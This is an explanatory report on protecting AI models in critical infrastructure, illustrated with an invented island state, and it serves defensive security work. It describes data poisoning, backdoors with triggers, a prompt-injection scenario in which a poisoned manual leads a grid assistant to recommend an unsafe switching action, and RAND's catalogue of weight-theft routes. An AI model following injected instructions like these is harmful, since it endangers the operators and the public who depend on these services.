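# Protecting AI systems in critical national infrastructure from unauthorised access, and why it matters to small states

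## What the AI systems in essential services consist of and how intruders reach them

Critical national infrastructure consists of the systems and organisations whose failure would seriously harm a country's safety, economy or essential services. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) lists energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and financial services as representative sectors. Governments do not count everything in these sectors as critical. Under the United Kingdom's official definition, given in *Critical National Infrastructure* by the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), an asset is critical if its loss or compromise could do major damage to essential services, or significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. The definition includes the essential workers who run the equipment. According to NPSA, a lead government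 department decides what meets the test in each sector.

An operator is an organisation, such as a power company, a hospital network or a government computing agency, that runs an essential service. A provider is a company that supplies an operator with AI models, cloud computing or software. A small state is a country that has few operators and few security specialists because its population and budget are small. There is no agreed size threshold.

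Operators have long used statistical forecasting, and they now also depend increasingly on artificial intelligence (AI) that learns from data. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks in the United States. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They point out that a control system that fails at a utility can leave homes without power or water, which is more serious than the unneeded fraud alert a failed model may produce at a bank.

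Protecting an AI system from unauthorised access means controlling who can read, change or stop each of its parts. These include the data, the computers that train the model, the trained model, the service through which people use it, and any copies that remain after it is retired. Several of these parts are often outside the operator's premises.

### Office computing and operational technology

Most infrastructure operators run two kinds of computing. Office computing handles email, billing and records. Operational technology monitors and controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the United States standards agency NIST, describes differences between the two that limit what an operator can do about security.

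| | Office computing | Operational technology |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting a machine | Usually acceptable | May be unacceptable while the process runs |
| Software changes | Prompt, often automatic | Thorough testing first, with outages planned days or weeks ahead |
| Typical service life | 3 to 5 years | 10 to 15 years, sometimes more than 20 |
| Technical support | Many possible suppliers | Usually a single supplier |

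If staff cannot restart a control computer whenever a security fix needs installing, known flaws tend to stay unfixed for longer.

AI is entering both kinds of computing. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. According to the guidance, predictive models mostly run close to the equipment, where they flag early signs of machine failure or estimate when maintenance will be needed. Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language, typically run on the business side, sometimes with data from the control network. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to use it.

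### An invented island state

This example uses an invented island state of 400,000 people, with one power and water company, one telecom company and one government computing agency. No electricity cable connects it to a neighbour.

The power company trains a demand-forecasting model on its own meter data. The model has 50 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Every evening it predicts the next day's demand hour by hour, and control-room staff use the prediction to decide which generators to start. The company may have to cut off whole districts if the forecast is too low, and it wastes fuel if the forecast is too high. This use is realistic, as *Unlocking AI’s Grid Modernization Potential*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends AI for short-term demand forecasting and for deciding which generators run.

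Control-room staff and a citizens' helpdesk also use an assistant that the government computing agency built on a large language model rented from a foreign provider. Engineers ask it about manuals and fault reports, and citizens ask it about bills, permits and clinic hours. Every question leaves the island, and every answer returns, over the telecom company's cable. If that cable breaks, the control room and the helpdesk both lose the assistant. The simultaneous loss of several services because they depend on the same thing is called a common-cause failure. The telecom and power companies also depend on each other, since the telecom company needs electricity and the power company needs the telecom network to collect its meter readings.

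The island has different work to do for each of the two systems. CISA and its partners distinguish between buying an AI system, building one and having a supplier adapt an existing one. A company that builds its own model has complete control over the design but must defend every stage itself. When an agency rents a model, the provider carries out the early stages, and the agency cannot inspect them closely or defend them.

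### One model from its first data to its last copy

A European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), divides the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. This section instead follows the island's forecasting model through the places where its parts are kept, which makes it easier to see who can access each part.

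**Data collection.** About 150,000 meters send a reading every half hour, roughly 7 million readings a day, over the telecom network into a database. The metering team and a few data engineers have permission to open it. ETSI calls people in this role data custodians, because they control the permissions and the integrity of the data. An intruder who reads the database can tell which homes are empty. Changing the data before training is data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in training data to change what the model learns. For example, lowering the recorded demand on hot evenings would make the model under-predict demand on those evenings. If an intruder cuts the feed, the model has to work from old readings. The company also holds more valuable data than meter readings. CISA gives particular weight to network diagrams, equipment inventories and control logic, which stay useful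 to an attacker for years, but adds that short-lived measurements can survive in statistical form inside a model that learned from them.

**Training.** The training program starts with 50 million arbitrary numbers, uses them to predict past demand, compares the result with what the meters recorded, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. The final numbers are the model weights, which determine what the model does. The data, code, computers and people that turn raw data into a trained model make up the training pipeline. On the island, the people are two data scientists and a system administrator, but anyone who writes a free software library that the code loads also has a kind of access. An intruder in the pipeline can copy the data, or delete the work and delay the next version. The most serious risk is a backdoor, hidden behaviour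 that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, because a test on ordinary days would probably not reveal it. ETSI requires developers to train in a dedicated environment, keep non-public training data there, and give each person only the access their job needs.

**Storage of the weights.** At four bytes per number, the weights take up about 200 megabytes and fit on any memory stick. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. Losing a demand forecast model does modest harm because few people elsewhere have a use for it, though a thief could take time to search the copy for inputs that mislead it. The rented language model's weights would have many possible buyers because the model is general-purpose, but they stay with the provider. An intruder with permission to write files can also replace the approved weights with altered ones or delete them. The usual check is a cryptographic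 hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, which changes if any part of the file changes. ETSI requires developers to release hashes for the model components that they pass to others. The check works only if the hash is stored where the intruder cannot edit it.

A deployment endpoint is the point where people or programs send inputs to a running model and receive its outputs. The forecasting model's endpoint serves a few dozen control-room staff and one scheduling program, while the helpdesk assistant's endpoint is open to the whole population. An intruder at either endpoint could read what others asked, alter an answer before it reaches the user, or flood the service until it stopped. The forecasting model also depends on outside data, such as tomorrow's temperature, and a false temperature produces a false forecast without any change to the model. The helpdesk assistant is also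 exposed to prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow an intruder's instructions.

Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario of this kind at an electricity grid operator. The operator's assistant draws on engineering manuals, fault tickets and suppliers' notices, and an attacker compromises one of those sources upstream. The assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An engineer short of time and tired of alarms may accept it because it looks like normal procedure. No step requires the attacker to enter the control room's own computers.

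**Updates.** The power company retrains its model every month and delivers each new version to a working service. An intruder who controls the delivery of updates can replace the model without touching any earlier stage, and one who can only block updates can still prevent old flaws from being fixed. ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests. With the assistant, the foreign provider decides when the underlying model changes, and the agency may notice only that the answers have changed. ETSI therefore advises developers to offer previews and numbered versions, so that operators can test a change before they adopt it.

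**Retirement.** Traces of old models remain in backups, on laptops and in contractors' accounts that nobody closed. ETSI requires operators to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details when they take a model out of service. It also advises them to make sure they can return to a known good state, which is a reason to keep at least one earlier version. The island's power company therefore has to guard any old model it keeps as carefully as the current one and destroy the others.

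### Intruders, errors and misuse

Unauthorised access means reading, changing or stopping part of a system without permission, or with permission obtained by deceit. The common routes are stolen passwords, software flaws, employees who exceed their permissions, and compromised suppliers. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between October 2024 and November 2025. Excluding errors and misuse, intruders first got in through software flaws in 31% of cases and through abused passwords in 13%. Third parties were involved in 48% of all breaches. This figure overlaps with the others because the flaw or password may belong to a supplier.

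These numbers cover organisations in general and fit infrastructure imperfectly. Verizon defines a breach as the confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. If an intruder stopped a pump but took no data, Verizon would class it as an incident, and the percentages would not include it.

Intruders differ in skill and aim. Thapa and colleagues consider opportunists, attackers with inside help, criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and state-backed groups. An opportunist will try a flaw that is already public, whereas a state can pay for new ones and wait. Intruders also differ in the access they already have. NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage of the life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev's NIST presentation on the same subject lists the capabilities as control over the training data, the model or the source code,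 or merely the ability to send queries, which any citizen of the island can do through the helpdesk.

AI models can make errors without any intruder being involved. CISA describes drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because conditions no longer resemble its training data, and hallucination, in which a language model makes up a plausible but false answer. If a large hotel opens on the island, the forecast may run low for weeks until the company retrains the model. To control room staff, this would look much like slow data poisoning, and they would need records of where the data came from and who had changed it to tell the two apart.

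Permitted users can also misuse a system by using it for something the owner forbids. Vassilev includes misuse among attackers' goals and defines it as deliberately getting around the technical restrictions that an owner has placed on a generative system. For example, a citizen might coax the helpdesk assistant into writing threats. Other misuse is well meant, as when an engineer pastes a network diagram into a personal chatbot account to solve a fault more quickly. According to Verizon, 67% of the people who use AI services on company devices do so through non-company accounts. Stronger passwords would not stop the citizen or the engineer, so it helps to treat misuse separately from intrusion, even though both can cause the same damage.

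### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only permitted people can read information. Integrity means that nobody can improperly change or destroy it. Availability means that permitted people can reach it reliably and in time. An intruder attacks confidentiality by reading something, integrity by changing it, and availability by stopping it.

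Office security programmes usually rank confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability. For operational technology, according to NIST, safety comes first, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality. Customers use electricity as it is generated, so an interruption can affect them immediately, and a treatment plant that adds the wrong dose of a chemical can harm people before anyone examines a log. A leaked old pressure reading harms almost nobody. Attackers' aims have also shifted. The US National Security Agency now warns of efforts to disrupt or destroy infrastructure as well as spy on it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

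Integrity may matter more than availability for AI. Staff notice when the island's forecast disappears and estimate demand from last week's figures, but they may follow a forecast that is 10% too low. The priorities also depend on the service. Confidentiality matters more at a hospital or tax office, because nobody can undo the disclosure of its records. It also matters indirectly at a power company. CISA warns that a central store of operational data can help an attacker design a more precise attack on the equipment.

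### The arithmetic of end-to-end protection

Protection is end-to-end when it covers every stage of a system's life. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, gives the reason for wanting it: a gap at one stage can undo the protection of the whole. Suppose that the island's forecasting model depends on eight links, namely the meter feed, the database, the code, the training computers, the stored weights, the endpoint, the update path and the archived copy. Suppose also that each link holds through a year with a probability of 98%, and that the links fail independently. The chance that all eight hold is

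0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

or about 85%. Roughly one year in seven would bring a break somewhere, although every link looks sound by itself. Making a single link perfect raises the total only to 87%, while letting one slip to 80% lowers it to 69%. Raising all eight to 99% gives 92%.

The percentages are illustrative, and the calculation makes two assumptions that real systems often violate. The first is that links fail independently. On an island where the same three people hold all the credentials, one stolen password may break several links at once. In the extreme case, all eight links hold in 98% of years and fail together in the other 2%, so failures are rarer but much worse. The second assumption is that one broken link means the whole system fails. If an intruder has to pass two independent barriers in turn, each with a 2% chance of failing, the chance of passing both is only 0.04%. Much of the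 disagreement about where to concentrate protection is about whether the parts of an AI system behave more like links or more like barriers.

Some specialists would apply ordinary cybersecurity to every stage because, they argue, most intruders use ordinary routes. Others would guard the weights of the most capable models like state secrets, and RAND has drawn up a scale of security levels for that purpose. Many engineers who build layered industrial networks expect some intruders to succeed and would limit what an AI system can reach and control. Supporters of national control want a country's data and models on computers it owns and under its own laws. Supporters of large foreign providers answer that these companies can afford defences that no small state could build.

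## The case for applying ordinary cybersecurity to every stage

National cyber agencies and standards bodies mostly treat an AI system as software and advise operators to extend the controls they already have. Organisations usually install AI in existing computing environments, so the joint government guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) advises them to secure those environments before the AI goes live. Microsoft keeps traditional controls in its AI risk assessment for the same reason. The US Department of Defense has tailored its existing risk-management process to AI, and the European standards body ETSI defines AI security as a subset of cybersecurity.

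The argument for ordinary cybersecurity is that intruders often get in by routes that don't depend on how a neural network works. In Verizon's breach data, software flaws and abused passwords together accounted for the first entry in 44% of cases. Applying those figures to AI is an extrapolation, but at least one recent case fits. Sharif, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a compromised Python package with 97 million monthly downloads that intercepted credentials for AI services in March 2026. Hiding malicious code in a popular package is an old technique, although the target in this case was new.

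Small operators have a further reason to start with ordinary cybersecurity. A better login system protects the billing database, email and control network as well as the model, whereas a specialised AI defence protects only the model.

### What each control stops

Strong authentication requires more than a password to log in, such as a physical security key, so an intruder who has stolen only the password cannot get in. Least privilege means giving each person and program only the permissions their work requires. An intruder who takes over a metering clerk's account can read meter data but cannot replace the weights. ETSI applies the same rule to the AI system, whose permissions on other systems must not exceed what it needs to function. The island's forecasting model has to read demand and weather data and write a forecast, so it should not have permission to start a generator.

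Requiring two people to approve each release stops an intruder with one stolen account, or one dishonest employee, from releasing an altered model. Suppose three employees can approve releases and each has a 2% chance of having their credentials stolen in a given year. If each can approve alone, the chance that an intruder gains the power to approve a release is about 6%. If two must agree, it falls to about 0.1%. These figures assume the thefts are independent, so the risk is higher if one deceptive email fools all three. ETSI does not require approval by two people. RAND comes close by recommending that organisations document and review every change to training data, model code and settings.

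Data scientists load outside libraries and run experimental code every day, so their computers are more exposed than a control-room server. When training and production are separate, an intruder on a training computer can reach the running model only through an approved release.

An inventory lists the models, datasets, libraries and servers in use, with their versions and connections. When someone announces a flaw in a library, staff can use the inventory to check quickly whether they use that library, though the inventory does not itself block attackers. The part that covers software components is often called a software bill of materials, and an AI bill of materials adds the models and data. ETSI advises developers who train on public data to record each source and when they obtained it, so that they can later check whether a reported poisoning attack affected their data.

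Logs record what people and programs did, which helps investigators work out when an intruder arrived and which model version is the last clean one. This works only if the intruder could not edit the logs, so they should go to a separate machine.

Tested backups and incident plans are for when the other controls fail. A backup that nobody has tried to restore may be incomplete. An incident plan sets out in advance who may switch the model off. ETSI requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan.

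### Signing a weight file and checking it at loading

Google (2025) points out that people cannot usefully inspect a model's weights, so tampering is hard to see. A digital signature reveals a change even if the intruder can edit the stored hash. A private key creates the signature, and a mathematically linked public key can only check it.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. NVIDIA, the chip company, uses the format for its own models and describes its contents. On the island, a monthly release could work like this:

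1. After the new model passes its tests, a program calculates a hash of every file in the release, including the weights and the settings. With the common SHA-256 method, each hash is 64 characters long.
2. The program writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest. It can add details such as the version number.
3. Two people approve the release, and one of them signs the manifest with the private key. The key stays on a hardware device that is locked away between releases.
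4. Staff copy the model files and the signature to the forecasting server. The signature is a separate file, so the model files themselves do not change.
5. Before loading the model, the server checks the signature with the public key. It then recalculates every hash and compares it with the manifest.
6. If anything differs, the server keeps the previous model running and alerts the team.

An intruder who alters the weights can also rewrite the manifest, but cannot sign the new manifest without the private key. The intruder could still reinstall an older model that has a genuine signature and perhaps a known flaw. The server should therefore reject any model with an older version number unless two people authorise the rollback.

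A company can also sign a model without keeping a long-lived key. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, ties a signature to a verified identity, such as a work account. The person checking the model names the identity they expect, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* explains that the project records each signing in a public log that only allows new entries to be added. If a thief signs something with a stolen identity, the identity's owner can find the unexpected entry in the log.

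Signing matters most when a model passes from one team to another, and OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a large general-purpose model is usually not the team that deploys it. A valid signature shows who approved the files and that the files have not changed since, but it cannot show that the model was sound at the time.

### Which controls recur in RAND's guide

Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, match safeguards to each phase of an AI system's life. Their guide for RAND has four stages: design, develop, deploy and operate. It groups controls into 15 families, and RAND places 11 of them in every stage:

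- identity and access control
- data governance and provenance
- secure development environments
- integrity of models and other files
- supply-chain security
- confidential storage
- input checks
- segmentation, which means dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot move freely to another, and related boundary controls
- logging and auditing
- security and safety testing
- incident response and change management

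A security officer who had never worked with AI would recognise nearly all of these. The repetition is deliberate, because the same family requires different work at each stage. For the island's model, access control means deciding first who may read the meter data, then who may enter the training environment, who may copy the weights, and finally who may query the running model.

RAND also ranked the controls within each stage by how much risk they could reduce. It matched each control to threats listed by OWASP, a software security foundation, and BIML, a machine-learning security institute, and calculated a weighted sum. The table lists the top two controls for five parts of an AI system.

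| Stage | What needs protection | Ranked first | Ranked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Data | Continuous monitoring for unauthorised access | Encryption and access controls for stored data |
| Develop | Training | Removing or disguising personal data and collecting less of it | Isolated training environments |
| Deploy | Model weights | Access according to role and privilege | Encryption, with access for authorised staff only |
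| Operate | Internal use | Regular monitoring and auditing of use | Strict input checks |
| Operate | Products for outside users | Strict input checks | Regular monitoring and auditing of use |

RAND offers the ranking only as a starting point. It is based on threats that experts have listed, not on measured intrusions. The lists also overlap. Model theft appears in more than one, so a control against it may score repeatedly for the same danger. The ranking also doesn't account for the cost or difficulty of each control. RAND's five controls for data include homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it but is slow and needs specialist skills. Hashing and signing rank last among the five controls for algorithms, although a small team could introduce them within days.

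### The NIST profiles and the ETSI baseline

NIST is adapting its general frameworks to AI in two documents, both unfinished. One is the Cyber AI Profile, now a preliminary draft, which applies NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework to AI (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). According to NIST, the profile covers securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The law firm Covington expects organisations that already use the framework to find the profile familiar (*NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

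Public comment on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. It had planned to release a fuller public draft that year, but in mid-November the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as reviewing comments. The page also used a new name for the project, in which "SI" stands for super intelligence.

The second document will deal specifically with critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposes a profile that would guide operators towards suitable risk-management practices and help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. The profile would take account of old equipment, scattered sites and limited resources, and would cover predictable behaviour, resistance to attack at every stage, and systems that fail safely or lose performance gradually. One example is an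 optimisation system that degrades gradually in bad conditions and alerts its human supervisors. When the note was issued on 7 April 2026, NIST had yet to write the profile and was inviting operators and others to join a community of interest. The island's engineers can learn from the note what NIST intends to cover, but not which controls to apply.

The European baseline is finished. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to earlier guidelines from the British and US cyber agencies and to a British government code of practice. ETSI sets out 13 principles across five phases and distinguishes requirements from recommendations. Apart from the controls already described, its requirements include:

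- AI security training that fits each employee's role
- an analysis of threats such as data poisoning, repeated whenever a new setting brings new risks
- security tests before a system goes into service
- fresh evaluations of any released model that an organisation intends to use
- a written justification for using a poorly documented or poorly secured model
- checks on outside providers

ETSI assigns these duties by role. The island's power company both develops and operates its forecasting model, so most of them fall on it. The government computing agency has to assess the foreign provider behind its assistant, and ETSI advises it to make sure its cloud contracts support the security requirements. ETSI also recommends independent security testers, whom the island would probably have to bring in from abroad. ETSI only recommends, rather than requires, the ability to restore a known good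 state. This looks too lenient for a power company, because a recovery plan is of little use without that ability.

### An order of work for three people

Suppose the power company's security team has three people, who also look after its office computers, pumps and generators. They cannot introduce every control at once, so the order matters.

The team should begin with accounts. Perhaps a dozen employees and a few suppliers can change the model, its data or its servers. Within a few weeks, the team can give each of them a security key, close old contractor accounts and abolish shared logins. This work requires finding every machine and account, so the team can write the first inventory at the same time, for which a spreadsheet is enough.

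Recovery comes next, because it helps whatever the cause of the failure. The team stores approved models, training data and code on media disconnected from the network, then restores them on a spare computer to check that the copies work. It should keep versions from several months, since slow data poisoning may already have affected the latest one. Control-room staff practise planning an evening from last week's demand figures. The incident plan should be on paper and include ways to contact people that do not depend on the telecom company.

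Separating training from production may take months, because changes to the control network need testing and planned outages. Signing and two-person approval should follow soon after. If the team introduced signing first, an intruder on a training computer might still be able to reach the forecasting server and switch off the signature check.

Detailed monitoring comes later than RAND's ranking suggests, because three people cannot watch screens day and night. The team should keep basic logs from the beginning but limit urgent alerts to a few events, such as a new model loading, a change in permissions or someone copying the whole meter database. Another useful alert would warn staff if the forecast differed by more than 10% from a simple estimate based on last week's demand.

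The company can leave homomorphic encryption and special hardware for protecting the weights until later, because someone replacing the weights is a greater threat to it than someone copying them.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Signatures and encrypted links both depend on public-key cryptography, part of which came into doubt in December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged owners of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods faster, according to MeriTalk's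 *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

*Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, from Firefox maker Mozilla, assumes for planning purposes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used public-key method. If the island relied on that method, such a state could forge the signature on an altered weight file and read the helpdesk's traffic to the foreign provider, including traffic it had recorded earlier. SHA-256 hashes do not use public keys, so comparing the weights with a hash kept offline would remain a useful second check.

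Connections between systems are easier to fix. According to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, the NSA recommends moving to version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Only that version supports the specified combinations of a post-quantum method with a conventional one, and the change often only requires new settings.

The company should also re-sign its models with a post-quantum method once its tools support one. Signatures made with ML-DSA, one standard method, are 2,420 bytes long, compared with 64 bytes for a common older method, according to Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*. The difference is negligible beside a 200-megabyte weight file. Public websites cannot yet obtain post-quantum certificates, though Mozilla notes that organisations can already use them in private certificate systems.

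Meters and control devices will take longest to upgrade. Some check software updates using a built-in method that nobody can change after purchase, and the NSA advises organisations to isolate and monitor systems they cannot upgrade. The Eurasia Review opinion article *The NSA’s Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* argues that buyers of long-lived equipment should require tested and costed cryptographic upgrades in their contracts. The island's team can begin by adding encryption methods to its inventory and asking suppliers which devices they can upgrade.

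### Attacks that pass every access check

The main objection to relying on ordinary controls is that someone can subvert a model without breaking any of them. Suppose an intruder tampers with several thousand meters so that they under-report demand on hot evenings. The readings come from genuine meters over encrypted links. Authorised data scientists use them to train a demand-forecasting model in an isolated environment, and two people approve and sign the result. The model's forecasts for hot evenings are then too low, even though every control has worked.

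The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that even unsophisticated poisoning can create subtle biases or backdoors that are hard to detect. ETSI largely agrees. It expects developers to discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, and warns that AI systems remain at higher risk even with controls in place. Prompt injection creates a similar problem, because an AI assistant with permission to read a supplier's notice will also read any malicious instructions in it.

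Defenders of ordinary controls reply that such controls still limit the damage. A manipulated assistant can change only what its account may change. Logs and inventories help staff trace the bad data, and stored versions let them return to an earlier model. This reply is convincing when the intruder needs the AI system to do something that requires permission, such as altering a file or opening a valve. It is weaker when a false answer is enough to cause harm, because control-room staff who trust a false forecast will act on it using their own valid permissions. Comparing the forecast with last week's demand would catch a large error, but a patient intruder could avoid setting off the alert by keeping the error below 10%.

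## The case for guarding model weights like state secrets

Researchers at RAND and the Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists, argue that owners of the strongest general-purpose models need to defend the weights against foreign intelligence services, because one file holds so much capability. This argument does not apply to the island's forecasting model, whose weights would be of little use to a thief.

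### Why stolen weights are stolen capability

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids this expense, along with the work of collecting data and improving the training methods. The thief still needs computers to run the model, but RAND estimated that running it costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the model's calculations, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

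A provider can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it has no such control over a stolen copy of its model on someone else's computers. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, adds that thieves can remove the safety training a model received before release. The owner cannot recall the copy. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly by 2024.

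RAND also focuses on weights because they are easier to guard than the other ingredients. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most users need only its answers. RAND leaves out models whose weights do not need to be secret, such as open-weight models, which anyone may download and run.

Thiergart argues that close competitors have more reason to sabotage each other, so security would still matter if rival countries could soon train equally good models and had less need to steal them. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also worries about tampering, because key industries increasingly depend on AI. A foreign state could plant a backdoor for wartime use that would not reduce the owner's profits in peacetime. A company that spent heavily on security while its competitors did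 not would also fall behind. Nevo concludes that the market will not provide enough protection and that the US government should help develop it.

### Thirty-eight routes in nine categories

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. It looked for a real attack of each kind. Where it found no public evidence, it relied on experts who knew of secret cases or thought such attacks were likely to emerge.

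| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw unknown to its maker |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | Using a weakness planted in an encryption method |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
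| Reaching protected data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a vendor that has access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Placing an agent among job applicants |

Some of these routes are cheap to exploit. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The weights are only as secret as the least protected route allows, because strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. Better passwords, for example, do nothing about a bribed engineer.

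The experts also scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for different attackers targeting an average technology company with basic defences. They judged eight routes feasible only for the two strongest classes of attacker. These scores are opinions, and the experts agreed much less about strong attackers than about weak ones. RAND argues that public evidence understates the danger because most state operations remain secret. This is plausible, but that secrecy makes the highest scores hard for outsiders to check.

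### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND sorts attackers by skill and resources into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each security level describes the defences likely to stop the class with the same number, and includes every measure from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, minimal permissions, access logs, regular software updates |
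| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, outside security tests, responders on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Few central copies, interfaces that hinder copying, two-person approval of sensitive code, staff screening |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing (hardware that protects weights during use) |
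| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation or special sealed hardware, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

Moving from SL2 to SL3 changes how employees work. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, even authorised researchers cannot read the weights directly. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, 50 may work with the weights freely in an isolated room, and 20 may make copies.

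SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four and SL5 eight, because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. Each layer counts as a barrier in the earlier calculation, so each makes theft less likely, provided they really are independent.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, but according to its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), companies can now use proven technology to build SL5 centres that run trained models. These centres would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them mainly for national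 security, emergency response and pilot projects.

### The 2026 SL5 Standard

The Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to Security Level 5 (SL5) within three to six months of deciding to do so, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. That is too little time to construct a shielded building or design a new chip. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on work that companies must begin years ahead to have the option of switching by 2028 or 2029. The standard is mainly for companies close to automating their own AI research, and it assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

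The preliminary draft, published in March 2026, contains 43 controls in 10 families. It adds stricter guidance to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Eleven controls cover communications and nine cover the supply chain. The other families cover access, configuration, device identity, physical protection, programme management, staff, purchasing and system integrity. A complete SL5 programme would need many more controls, which the Task Force plans to map in later versions.

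The standard's building requirements borrow from US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The protected areas have no windows unless safety codes require them, and shielding stops radio signals from escaping. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must always be present. The network inside has no connection to any outside network. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and run only approved, signed code. Each enclave must fit in a single facility.

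AI chips in the enclaves must block the host computer from accessing their memory, encrypt the data they exchange and resist physical tampering. Current commercial chips do not meet all of these requirements. Companies need to approach chip makers during the design phase, because nobody can add such features to a finished chip.

Every job is assigned one of five sensitivity levels. Employees at the lowest level undergo new checks every 18 months. Those at the highest level undergo them every 13 months, along with interviews and intensive monitoring of their work on protected systems, and they face restrictions after they leave.

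The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in outside data. It also expresses doubt that encryption can protect long-distance links against the strongest states. If it cannot, companies would have to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model at several sites. It is also unclear whether suitable chips will arrive in time, and how much assurance a company gains from certifying its own buildings.

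### Why limits on outgoing data help

A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Suppose an intruder has defeated every other defence, but the hardware lets out only 10 megabits a second. Copying the weights then takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800,000 seconds

or about nine days. The copying would use the whole connection throughout, which gives staff time to notice and stop it. The island's 200-megabyte forecasting model would leave in 160 seconds, under three minutes, so the same limit does not protect it.

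Even the large model could be stolen in less than nine days. RAND advises owners to assume that a thief will reduce each weight to 4 bits, because such copies still perform reasonably well. That cuts the file to 250 gigabytes and the time to just over two days. Part of a model may also be useful without the rest, so RAND suggests setting limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is. On that assumption, the theft takes less than a day.

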